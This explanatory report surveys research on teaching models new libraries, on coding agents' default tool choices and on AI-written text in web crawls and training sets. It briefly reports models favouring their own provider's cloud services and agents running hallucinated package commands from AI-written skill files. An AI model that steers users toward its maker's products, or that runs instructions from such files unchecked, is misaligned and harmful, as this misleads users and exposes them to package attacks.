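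1. The model receives the descriptions of one to five functions, with a preference for those it has covered least, and writes a task and a solution.
2. It combines two or three existing exercises into a new one that uses more of the library.
3. The system discards any solution that is not valid Python, then runs the rest against tests that the model has written.
4. A model checks that the task is realistic and that the solution does what the task asks.

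Each model wrote its own training exercises this way, 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained models with the same models given the description of every function a task needed. The table shows how often a single attempt passed all the tests.

| Library and model | No help | Descriptions | PriCoder | Both |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| ndonnx, DeepSeek 6.7B | 20.4% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
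| ndonnx, Qwen 7B | 23.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| ndonnx, Llama 8B | 15.9% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| numba-cuda, DeepSeek 6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| numba-cuda, Qwen 7B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| numba-cuda, Llama 8B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

In five of the six cases, practice helped more than having exactly the right descriptions, because a model can have the descriptions and still leave out a function it needs. In one task, a model had to multiply the values in an array and had the descriptions of both necessary functions. It called the one that multiplies but left out the one that first converts the array to the library's own type. After PriCoder's training, the models called an average of 62% of the functions that an ndonnx task needed, compared with 47% when they had the descriptions and no training. A good tutorial also shows which functions to use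 together.

The checks also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on unfiltered exercises, its score fell by about 4 points on ndonnx and 7 on numba-cuda. Asking the model for exercises without the gradual build-up or the checks added only 10 points on ndonnx and 2 on numba-cuda.

This is good evidence that a small model can write useful lessons about a library it has never seen. It is weaker evidence against relying on documentation, because the models could not run their code during the test and the descriptions contained no worked examples. An agent could have seen the error about the array and added the missing conversion. The trained models were also small, but even DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, passed only 39% of the numba-cuda tasks when given the right descriptions.

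Other researchers have made lessons without running any code. *Knowledge-Graph-Driven Data Synthesis for Low-Resource Software Development* (2025) generated questions and programs purely from the documentation of HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. A small Qwen model trained on them outperformed GPT-4o, a larger model that had not been. *STILTS-NLI* (2026) did much the same for STILTS, a specialised command-line tool for processing tables of data, and produced a few thousand pairs of requests and commands. Some of the models the project tried could not fit the whole manual into their context, and the best examples came from a system that could work from all of it.

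### What rewriting cannot add

A rewritten manual contains many more words than the original but no new observations of the tool. Yang and colleagues describe EntiGraph as rearranging what the source contains so that a model can learn it more easily. Their mathematical model treats knowledge as a set of links between things. If a document links A to B and B to C, a rewrite can state the link between A and C, which the reader would otherwise have to work out. In slightly simplified form, the share of links that a model knows after *t* rounds of rewriting is

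Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

Here *p* is the share of links that the source states outright, and C is roughly the share that follows from chains of stated links. The sum divides the links into groups, where μₖ is the size of a group and aₖ is the chance that one round of rewriting produces a given link from that group. As *t* grows, the sum shrinks to zero and knowledge levels off at p + C. If Gridlark's manual stated 10% of the links and another 50% followed from them, rewriting could not teach a model more than 60% of the links.

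The writing model can also add information from its earlier training. In a Gridlark lesson, it might explain what a spreadsheet formula is or warn about a mistake that is common in similar libraries. But it can't reliably describe how Gridlark 2 differs from those libraries unless the manual covers the differences, and a wrong guess would put an error into the training data.

Running the code does provide new facts, because the results depend on how the library behaves. In PriCoder, for example, running a solution can show that the model has misused one of the library's functions. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) collected such facts in *CodeAlchemy* by running more than 1.3 million files that used some 5,000 libraries and recording what happened at each step. When they asked models to predict these records from the code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was exactly right only 5.6% of the time. A current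 model would probably do better, but the result shows how much a run can add to what a model infers from reading the code.

Suppose the new `open_sheet` function also skips hidden rows, and Gridlark's makers forgot to document this. The table shows where a model could learn several facts about version 2.

| Fact about Gridlark 2 | Rewriting the manual | Running experiments | A user's bug report |
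| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `load_sheet` is now `open_sheet` | Yes, from the release notes | Yes, the old name causes an error | Yes, if the report includes the code |
| Old programs that open password-protected files need two changes | Yes, by combining two pages | Yes, with a protected file | Yes, if an upgrade failed |
| `open_sheet` skips hidden rows | No | Only with a suitable file and a known total | Yes, once someone notices a wrong total |
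| Dates go wrong alongside another package | No | Only with that package present | Yes |
| A popular payroll program exports files that Gridlark can't read | No | Only with one of those files | Yes |

An agent could discover any of these facts by experiment, but it would have to know what to try. Testing each of sixty functions alongside each of a thousand popular packages would take 60,000 experiments, even without varying the files or settings. The agent can learn from a bug report which of these combinations has caused trouble. The report also records facts from outside the library, such as what the payroll program exports.

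Agents can also publish what they run into, as they do on Stack Overflow for Agents. Models can't generate experience of real use from a tool's manual, but either people or agents can write that experience down.

### Training on results instead of explanations

A developer can also train a model on a library without giving it any lessons. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For coding tasks, the score can come from running the model's code and checking the output.

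*Selective Left-Shift* (2026) applies this to programming languages for which there is little training data. It starts with problems that don't depend on any language, each with inputs and the correct outputs. The method then has three phases:

1. A model tries to solve the problems in the new language and uses errors from the compiler and the tests to correct itself.
2. The model trains on the programs that this produces, so that it learns the basic rules of the language.
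3. The model practises by reinforcement learning, with the correct outputs as the standard.

The third phase uses a method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem. In its usual form, the training signal for attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the attempt's score, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the spread of the scores in the group. If two of eight attempts pass and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the spread about 0.43. The successful attempts get a signal of about +1.7, which makes the model more likely to write similar programs, and the failures get about −0.6.

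If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing. This is why the second phase comes before this one. A model that always writes `load_sheet` would fail every Gridlark task and never learn that `open_sheet` works. To succeed occasionally, it needs help such as the manual, a list of the functions or a few correct examples.

The approach should suit many new libraries, because they often do the same jobs as older ones. A developer could take tasks written for another spreadsheet library, keep the files and the correct totals, and require the model to use Gridlark. The scoring program would have to check that the model did so, because Zhang and colleagues found that untrained models passed some of their tasks by writing ordinary Python instead of using the library. Features that no older library has would need new tasks. A model would also get no practice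 with password-protected files unless a task included one.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at using documentation. *ReCode* (2025) trains models on tasks that come with a note about a changed function, so they learn to follow the note rather than their memory. The training is not meant to store the changed functions in the weights. If the skill of following such notes carries over to other libraries, a developer would not have to repeat the training for each new release.

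### Weights or retrieval

Retrieval is much faster to update than the weights. Gridlark's makers can publish a corrected page in the morning, and agents can read it that afternoon. To update the weights, someone has to generate the lessons, train the model and check that it still works. Users of commercial models have to wait for the developer to do this.

Whether writing lessons costs less than having agents read the manual depends on how much the tool is used. If Gridlark's manual had 100,000 tokens and a developer expanded it as much as EntiGraph expanded its source, the lessons would come to 35 million tokens. An agent that reads 5,000 tokens of the manual per session would take 7,000 sessions to read that many. A popular library reaches that number quickly, but a company's internal tool might never reach it. This comparison leaves out the cost of training, and writing a token generally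 costs more than reading one. The developer would also have to redo part of the work whenever the library changed.

Lin and colleagues point out that retrieval takes ongoing resources too, since a system must store and search the documents and then process a longer context for every request. They also expect a model to make better connections between facts in its weights than between pages it has just looked up.

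Whether training a model on new material is more reliable than giving it the text depends on the task. On EntiGraph's documents, the small Llama model scored 60.4% with retrieval and 56.2% from training. On simple facts, Active Reading did as well as giving the model the right article, but on financial reports it did much worse. PriCoder did better than giving the model documentation in most cases. This may be because PriCoder's models practised the task they later had to do, while the others trained mainly on facts.

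Repeated updates can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. O'Neill and colleagues taught their models twenty facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. Models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of the questions correctly, while those trained on varied examples answered 46%. Varied examples in later training protected earlier facts however the model had learned them. A model with the fact in its prompt scored 91%, though under the more lenient grading. A developer would normally add many facts at once and mix in older text, which helps to prevent forgetting, so the experiment is closer to a worst case.

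Models often retained traces of facts they could no longer answer questions about. Among the facts that models had learned by repetition and then completely failed to use, the statement of a typical fact kept about 69% of the probability it had gained in training. Old knowledge can thus remain after a model learns something new, which may be one reason models go back to using retired functions.

Training a model on one library can also make it worse at unrelated work. PriCoder's models usually lost no more than two or three points on general programming exercises, but in the worst case a score fell from 66% to 60%. The retrieval systems in the same study did more harm because they added pages about the library to every request, including unrelated ones. One of them cut Qwen's score on a set of simple exercises from 85% to 53%. The systems also retrieved only 4% to 23% of the functions that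 a task needed. A current agent, by contrast, can decide when to search and try again if it finds nothing useful.

Developers can combine training with retrieval. On EntiGraph's documents, the combination scored 62.6%, slightly more than retrieval alone. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training a model and also giving it the right descriptions worked better than doing either alone, for every model and library. But trained models given pages from an ordinary search often did slightly worse than they did with no pages.

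## Which technologies models choose by default

In the tests of training and documentation described so far, the model was told which library or language to use, but users often don't specify one. Someone who asks an agent to add up twelve monthly sales files may never have heard of Gridlark, so the agent chooses the library. If agents don't choose new tools in such cases, those tools will gain few users, and few people will be able to explain them.

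### Older libraries in single answers

For *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library, without naming one. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. They also asked each model 100 times to write the first code for projects such as a web server. They then compared established libraries with rivals that were gaining stars (users' bookmarks) faster on GitHub.

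| Purpose | Established library | Use | Faster-growing rival | Use |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | :--- | ---: |
| Tables of data | pandas (2010) | 58% | Polars (2020) | 0% |
| Web servers | Flask (2010) | 88% | FastAPI (2018) | 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% | Ray (2016) | 16% |

The rival tools had been public for years, so the models had probably seen them in training. A default is therefore different from staleness, because a model can know about a tool and still not choose it.

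Twist and colleagues asked models to write code for five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. When asked to rank suitable languages instead, the models rarely put Python near the top. Their first recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

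These models are now several generations old, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest, was already an exception. It used FastAPI in 48% of its web servers and Flask in 39%.

### What coding agents install

A coding agent can install the tool it chooses, so the user may never consider another. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 100 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects. They used three models, repeated each request three times, and got 2,073 answers with an identifiable choice.

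For some tasks, the agent nearly always chose the same technology. It chose GitHub Actions for automated testing 94% of the time and Stripe for payments 91% of the time. It mentioned Redux 23 times but never made it the first choice, even though Redux has long been a standard library for managing data in web applications.

The largest shift was in libraries that connect JavaScript programs to databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, released in 2019, in 11 of 14 answers and Drizzle, released in 2022, in the other three. Claude Opus 4.5 chose Drizzle in 9 of 15, and the newer Opus 4.6 chose it in all 15. Ong and Vikati attribute such shifts to more recent training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because much of the change appeared between two models of the same generation. The result shows that models can stop choosing an established tool. It doesn't show that they will choose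 one released last month, because Drizzle was about four years old by then.

The change persisted in Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up in which a later Claude model chose Drizzle over Prisma by 13 to 1. The model's most common choice overall was to write its own code instead of using an outside tool. It did so in 21.4% of cases, compared with about 11% two generations earlier. The main competitor for a small library like Gridlark may therefore be thirty lines of code that the agent writes itself.

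Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) compared agents from different companies in 16,893 sessions, of which it has published 5,292. The agents worked on realistic projects with one service removed, and a model played the user. All three agents chose the same tool in only 42% of the comparisons. They also differed in how often they searched the web before deciding:

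- Codex searched in 94% of sessions.
- Cursor relied on the web in about two thirds.
- Claude Code searched in about 30%, but in about 80% when choosing a sandbox service (a place to run code safely), a newer kind of product.

A model can find tools missing from its training data by searching. However, Claude Code apparently searched least in fields where it already had a default choice, which are the fields where a new competitor most depends on search to be found.

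The choices also depended on how the researchers set up the conversation. When Armature told agents to proceed without asking questions, the agents tended to build everything themselves. When a simulated user could approve recommendations, agents began choosing Cloudflare's storage service in sessions where they had always used Amazon's. Armature sells marketing services to the makers of such tools, and Amplifying sells similar services, so both benefit if vendors believe agents' choices matter.

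### Influences other than popularity

Some defaults favour the company that made the model. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested ten models whose makers or partners also sell cloud services, on 20 tasks that several companies' services could do. They measured each model's bias as

bias = average over tasks of (p_model − p_controls),

where p_model is the share of answers in which the model used its own company's services, and p_controls is the share in which three unaffiliated models used those same services. If Amazon's model chose Amazon half of the time and the unaffiliated models did so 35% of the time, the bias would be 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes most of the effect of popularity, which should influence all the models.

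In single answers, six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias of up to 18.8 points. When models worked as agents on ten-file projects, the bias reached 39.2 points. Early choices also tended to persist. In the strongest case, after an agent had used its own company's service in the first file, that company's services made up 90.3% of the choices in later, unrelated files.

Existing code has an even stronger influence. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four agents on choices of coding style, such as how to name data fields. With no earlier example, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When the project's existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the project in 359 of 360 runs. The paper tested style rather than tools, but if agents choose tools the same way, their defaults matter mainly when a project starts or needs something new.

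*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to established public projects. The agents used 3,988 different external libraries, far more than models use in single answers, but only 1.3% of the changes added a library that the project did not already have. People had therefore probably chosen many of these libraries before the agents used them.

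### The popularity loop

Many programmers worry that these defaults reinforce themselves. AI Focus' *dead framework theory* argues that React, a widely used framework for building web pages, has become practically impossible to displace. The proposed loop has four links:

1. A popular tool has more public code and writing about it than its rivals.
2. Models trained on that text use the tool more reliably and choose it more often.
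3. People accept the models' choice, so more new projects use the tool.
4. Those projects add to the text from which later models learn.

AI Focus adds a second loop involving companies such as Replit and Bolt, which let people build applications by describing them. These companies tell their models to use React because developers already know how to maintain it.

Researchers have measured the first half of the second link fairly well. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to solve 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The models succeeded significantly more often in mainstream languages than in niche ones such as Erlang and Racket. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found similar gaps between libraries that do the same job. But Gu and colleagues gave the models a single attempt,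 with no chance to correct errors. The best agents can now handle even joke languages when they can run their code, so the advantage of popular tools has probably shrunk for them.

It is less clear that a large amount of text causes a model to choose a tool. Ong and Vikati point out that a model may choose a tool because it appears often in the training data or because it is better, and their study can't separate the two. Amplifying reports that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, make different choices when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. This suggests that training text matters, though different tools may also suit developers in different countries.

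The third link is mostly conjecture. AI Focus cites BuiltWith, a company that tracks web technology, which counted more than 13 million new React sites in a year. HTTP Archive shows no growth over the period it covers, perhaps because it leaves out sites that hardly anyone visits. AI Focus acknowledges that the growth of React and the growth of AI coding may only be correlated. To test the link, researchers would need to compare projects whose developers left the choice of technology to an agent with similar projects whose developers did not.

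The fourth link has changed since people began to ask chatbots for help. People now ask so few questions on Stack Overflow that wider use of a technology no longer reliably leads to more human explanations, but it still leads to more code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports 16.46 million public code changes credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. The loop could therefore continue through code that agents write, even if people stop writing tutorials.

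This kind of loop increases concentration only if models choose the leading tool more often than people do. Suppose 60% of spreadsheet programs use an older library and 40% use Gridlark. If agents choose in the same proportions, the shares don't change. If agents always choose the older library and the number of programs doubles, its share rises to 80%. Near-unanimous defaults such as GitHub Actions could have this effect, but defaults can also switch. Once Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time, the loop favoured the newer tool.

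### Adoption of new tools since 2023

If the loop were strong enough to stop new technology, fewer people might bother to create any. Malo and colleagues tracked how fast the number of new packages per month was growing on PyPI, the main collection of Python libraries, and crates.io, its Rust equivalent.

| Period | PyPI, yearly growth | crates.io, yearly growth |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Before ChatGPT | 26% | 39% |
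| December 2022 to January 2025 | 1% | 19% |
| From February 2025, when coding agents arrived | 23% | 123% |

The figures rule out a general decline in the creation of new tools. They don't show that anyone uses the new packages, some of which may be spam. A surge in new packages could even make a good library harder to notice.

Software for building AI agents is a useful case because nearly all of it is recent. *ADK Arena* (2026) measured the use of 51 such frameworks. LangGraph, OpenAI Agents and PydanticAI, all released after ChatGPT, were among the five most downloaded, so new frameworks can still spread quickly. But the top five received more than 93% of all downloads, while 20 others each had fewer than 100,000 a month. It was also easier for new tools to spread in this field than in databases or web pages, because there was no long-established leader to displace.

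Such concentration is not new. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites earlier research on JavaScript frameworks in which popular tools attracted still more users. To blame AI, researchers would have to show that concentration has increased beyond this older pattern.

Changes in the popularity of programming languages don't fit a simple loop either. TypeScript overtook Python on GitHub in August 2025, even though models' preference for Python should have strengthened Python's lead. According to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, the number of TypeScript contributors grew by about 67% in a year, compared with 49% for Python. However, TypeScript dates from 2012, and six established languages accounted for nearly 80% of new projects, so the change was in the order of the leading languages.

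Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, provide the best direct evidence that AI can broaden programmers' choices. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python and applied it to the public work of about 200,000 developers up to the end of 2024. They compared each developer's work at different times and estimated that when AI wrote 30% of the code, developers tried 2.2% more libraries that were new to them and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries.

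These effects are small, and the method can't prove that AI caused them. A library can also be new to a programmer but old and popular. But Daniotti and colleagues also found more combinations that no one had used before, which is hard to reconcile with AI simply pushing everyone towards the same tools. Their data ends before coding agents became common, so it offers little evidence about what happens when the agent chooses. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) is a plan for an experiment that would test whether agents told to use an existing library keep choosing the same one.

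### What a tool's maker can do

More tutorials would not help a tool that models already mention but rarely choose. Its makers need to find out why agents reject it. Pinggy's *what ai coding agents pick for your stack*, a summary of Armature's data, reports that agents mentioned the web-hosting company Netlify 152 times and chose it six times. In the same sessions, agents repeatedly chose the email service Postmark over its competitor Mailgun after reading about a one-day retention limit on Mailgun's free plan. Better teaching material would not remove that limit, though Mailgun could change it.

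Makers can test this directly. Gridlark's makers could give several agents twenty spreadsheet tasks that don't name a library, then record what the agents install and read the reasons they give. They could then change the documentation and repeat the tasks. Amplifying (2026) sells this kind of testing, but a small project could do a basic version itself.

Gridlark's makers could also publish a starter project that uses the library, since agents usually build on the code they find. A user who has decided on Gridlark can get much the same result with one line in the project's AGENTS.md file. Neither step reaches people who have never heard of Gridlark, so its makers still need some publicity among programmers.

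For agents that search the web, a technology's official website may matter more than tutorials elsewhere. Armature found that nine in ten of Codex's searches used commands such as `site:`, which restricts results to one website, to focus on trusted sources or a specific product. Such searches might never return an excellent tutorial on an unknown blog. But once an agent knows that Gridlark exists, it could find a clear official page comparing Gridlark with older libraries, including its limits and the tasks it does better.

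## How much of the web is written by AI, and how much of it reaches training

Estimates of the share of the web written by AI range from 10% to 50%, mainly because researchers counted different things. Most of them used Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that scans the public web about once a month and offers the results to anyone. Developers also take training text from Common Crawl, so models can end up being trained on the AI writing in it.

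### All pages and new articles

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The pages could be in any language but had to have at least 500 characters of main text. The researchers scored each page with detectors, programs that judge from the wording whether a model wrote a text, and corrected the results for the detectors' known errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

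The share varies a great deal across the web.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
| :--- | ---: |
| On the most linked sites | 11.6% |
| On the least linked sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com sites | 29.5% |
| On .org sites | 14.6% |
| On .edu sites | 6.1% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% |

The most linked group has about 900 sites, including Wikimedia and WordPress.org. The least linked group contains 90% of all sites, mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A programmer's personal blog would usually rank near the bottom, where AI text has spread fastest, though the study didn't look at programming blogs separately.

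*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, puts the share about twice as high but reports that it has stopped growing. Graphite took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, sorted them by publication date and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. It counted an article as AI-generated if AI had written most of it. That was true of 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest in AI-generated articles because they do badly in search results.

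The two findings are compatible because Graphite measured new articles, while Visokay and colleagues measured every page in the archive, old or new. Suppose a small web has 1,000 pages, all written by people, and gains 200 pages a year, half of them written by AI. AI's share of new pages stays at 50%, but its share of all pages rises from zero to 8.3% after one year, 14.3% after two and 18.8% after three. The definitions differ too, since Visokay and colleagues also counted pages that AI had only edited.

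This example doesn't explain why growth has sped up since 2025, because its yearly gain shrinks. Some of the extra growth probably comes from pages that Graphite left out, such as product pages and company sites. The writing on some older sites has also changed. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) examined 34,172 sites with pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, and on 14% of them the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. Sites that switch to AI text may also publish more. In a separate sample, long-running sites that now consist mostly of AI text had typically gained new archived pages 2.3 times as fast since ChatGPT's release as before it, while other sites had slowed to 0.7 times their earlier rate.

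### What detector errors do to the estimates

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date.

Pew's 10% is far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages a month later, although both teams used Pangram's free detector. One reason is that Visokay's team left out very short pages, and only about 58% of archived pages were long enough to count. Even if the short pages contained no AI text, including them would lower the 32.8% only to about 19%, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences. According to its methodology, Pew set its own threshold for calling a page AI-written and reported the share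 of flagged pages without correcting it for errors.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages it catches. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 pages, and a detector has a false-positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%.

- It flags 80 of the 100 AI pages and misses 20.
- It also flags 18 of the 900 human pages.
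- In total it flags 98 pages, or 9.8%, and 18 of those 98 flags (about 18%) are wrong.

The total is almost exactly right because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but people wrote almost one in five of the flagged pages. How well the errors cancel depends on how many of the pages AI actually wrote. If AI had written only 10 of the 1,000 pages, the detector would flag about 28, and roughly 71% of those flags would be wrong.

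Researchers who know both error rates can work backwards from the share of flagged pages to the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the first example, this gives (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.10. Visokay and colleagues used a version that let the error rates vary with the kind of page. They measured false positives on snapshots from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. Pangram's free detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, so an uncorrected count would have been badly wrong for some parts of the web.

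Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent pages AI wrote. Visokay and colleagues took it from collections of labelled text, much of it written by older models. They assumed that sensitivity could change once after 2021 and then stay constant. Their second detector, Binoculars, was hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the result depends mainly on the first, Pangram. Their estimate for August 2026, 22.9% to 24.4%, is that precise only if these assumptions hold.

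He and colleagues found that Binoculars missed every site they generated with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. This may explain why they classified 25.0% of the sites that first appeared in their sample in early 2025 as AI-written, but only 20.9% of those that first appeared in early 2026. They counted a site as AI-written only if most of its text was, judging from 15 pages, and they treat their figures as lower bounds.

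A drop in detector sensitivity could also make the growth of AI text seem to stop. In the example with 1,000 pages, a detector that caught only 40% of AI text would flag 5.8% of pages instead of 9.8%. This probably doesn't explain Graphite's plateau, because its three detectors missed an average of less than 2% of the articles it generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

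### Tutorials, README files and documentation

Nobody appears to have broadly measured how much of the text in programming blogs, documentation sites or README files (the introductory pages of software projects) is written by AI, but several narrower results give a rough idea.

AI text is common in search results for practical questions. In 2025, He and colleagues searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 articles on wikiHow, a site of everyday instructions. For 43.8% of these queries, at least one of the first ten results came from a site written mostly by AI. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others. A coding agent that searches the web could read such pages before any developer trains a model on them. But the queries were about everyday tasks such as household repairs, so the results are only a rough guide to searches about Gridlark.

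Many programmers blog on Medium and Substack. According to Pangram's figures for April to June 2026, reported in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, AI wrote 31% of the longer posts scanned on Medium and 10% of those on Substack. The figures cover every subject, so the shares for programming posts could be much higher or lower.

*Code2Doc* (2025) flagged 2.9% of its samples of documentation inside code as probably AI-written. It looked for stock phrases and descriptions that contained nearly every standard part, such as the inputs, the result, the possible errors and an example. Those rules would miss short AI-written notes and flag thorough documentation written by a person.

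Detectors seem to be unreliable on technical text in general. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran several on established software projects and found that the share of code they flagged mostly fell over time. In Kafka, a widely used data-streaming system, it fell from 41.38% to 25.68%. Programmers almost certainly used more AI over those years, so the detectors were probably reacting to the code's regular style.

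Programmers' own statements confirm that AI writes some documentation but don't show how much, because many people who use AI this way don't mention it. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) found open-source developers who said they had used ChatGPT for README files, user guides, API specifications and release notes. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) counted 176 mentions by developers of using AI for source files and 135 for other files, such as documentation and configuration.

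### Invented tools in AI-written instructions

Nobody appears to have counted how often AI-written tutorials contain outdated or invented functions, either. *Developers and Generative AI* judged about 90% of documentation uses to be successful, but it covered only 46 cases, all from people who had disclosed their use of AI. One contributor, who admitted not knowing how to write installation commands, proposed some for a project's documentation after asking ChatGPT.

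The best direct evidence is a case from January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, the security researcher Eriksen traced a nonexistent tool called `react-codeshift` to a collection of 47 AI-written skills that someone had added to a public project three months earlier. At least two of the skills included instructions for agents to run it. The model had apparently blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By the time Eriksen found the error, it was in 237 public projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

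Eriksen registered the name with an empty package so that nobody could use it for an attack. After the first day it still got one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions. All 237 cases came from one original, mostly as direct copies, so they are evidence of how one error spreads rather than how often models make errors. None of the projects was major.

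Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, described an earlier case in which a larger company, Alibaba, made the same kind of mistake. Models kept recommending a nonexistent package, `huggingface-cli`, to people who wanted a real tool with a similar name, and Alibaba copied the invented command into the README of one of its public projects. A researcher uploaded an empty package under that name, and it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

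Both errors were easy to confirm because anyone could check that the packages didn't exist. Outdated functions are harder to spot because they once existed and still appear in older tutorials that were correct when written. Ashik and colleagues found that models often write the old version of a function even when given its new documentation, so AI-written tutorials about recently changed tools probably contain many such errors. Nobody seems to have checked a large sample of published tutorials for them.

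### From a crawl to a training set

A page in Common Crawl has to pass several filters before a model learns from it. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how the makers of FineWeb, an open training set of 15 trillion tokens, prepared their text:

1. A program extracts the text from each page.
2. Filters remove adult sites, pages that don't appear to be in English, and pages that are repetitive or of obviously poor quality.
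3. Deduplication removes near-copies within each snapshot.
4. Further rules about the form of the text remove more pages.

A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, adds a small classifier model that scores each page for educational value, leaving only 1.3 trillion tokens. *AICC* (2025) uses similar steps in a different order and also removes exact copies.

Filters can remove a large part of a crawl, so the share of AI text in a training set could be very different from its share of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which only 5.5% of a set of pages with comment sections passed filters like those used for Dolma 3, an open training set.

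To find near-copies, a program typically breaks each page into short, overlapping runs of words and checks how many runs two pages share. If two Gridlark tutorials have 400 runs each and 380 appear in both, they share 380 of 420 distinct runs, or about 90%, and the program would probably keep only one of them. Deduplication should therefore remove most copies of the `react-codeshift` instructions, though not the Japanese translation. It filters out little AI text in general, because a model that writes fifty tutorials on the same function can word each one differently.

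Rules about form don't catch AI text either, since they screen out garbled or repetitive writing and models write fluently. Before looking for AI text, He and colleagues applied Dolma's quality rules to every page and removed duplicates, so all the AI-written sites they found were made up of pages that had passed both steps. They didn't measure AI text before filtering, so their results can't show whether the filters removed more human pages or more AI pages.

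Such filtering rules may even harm good tutorials. Dolma's rules remove lines that don't end in punctuation, which would include headings and many lines of code. FineWeb left that rule out.

### Filters that judge quality

A classifier that scores quality can score a document highly for its style rather than its substance, so it may not separate a good tutorial from a careless AI-written one. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) rewrote documents in the style of Wikipedia, which models can easily produce. This reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision for about 7% of them, letting in text that it would otherwise have rejected.

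Some quality classifiers may favour AI text. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the classifier for the open training set DCLM was trained with model-written text as its examples of good text and ordinary web pages as the contrast. This could teach a classifier to prefer the way models write, though nobody appears to have measured how strong that preference is.

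Filters for code have a similar weakness. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a public filtering process kept 93.6% of a set of machine-generated code samples, two thirds of which were faulty, and 95.0% of real code.

Developers could also filter out AI text with a detector. In the example with 1,000 pages, removing the 98 flagged pages would leave 902, of which AI wrote 20. That would cut the AI share from 10% to 2.2%, but people wrote 18 of the removed pages. If the detector caught only 40% of AI text, the share would fall only to 6.4%. A detector would also remove good lessons that a model had written for training.

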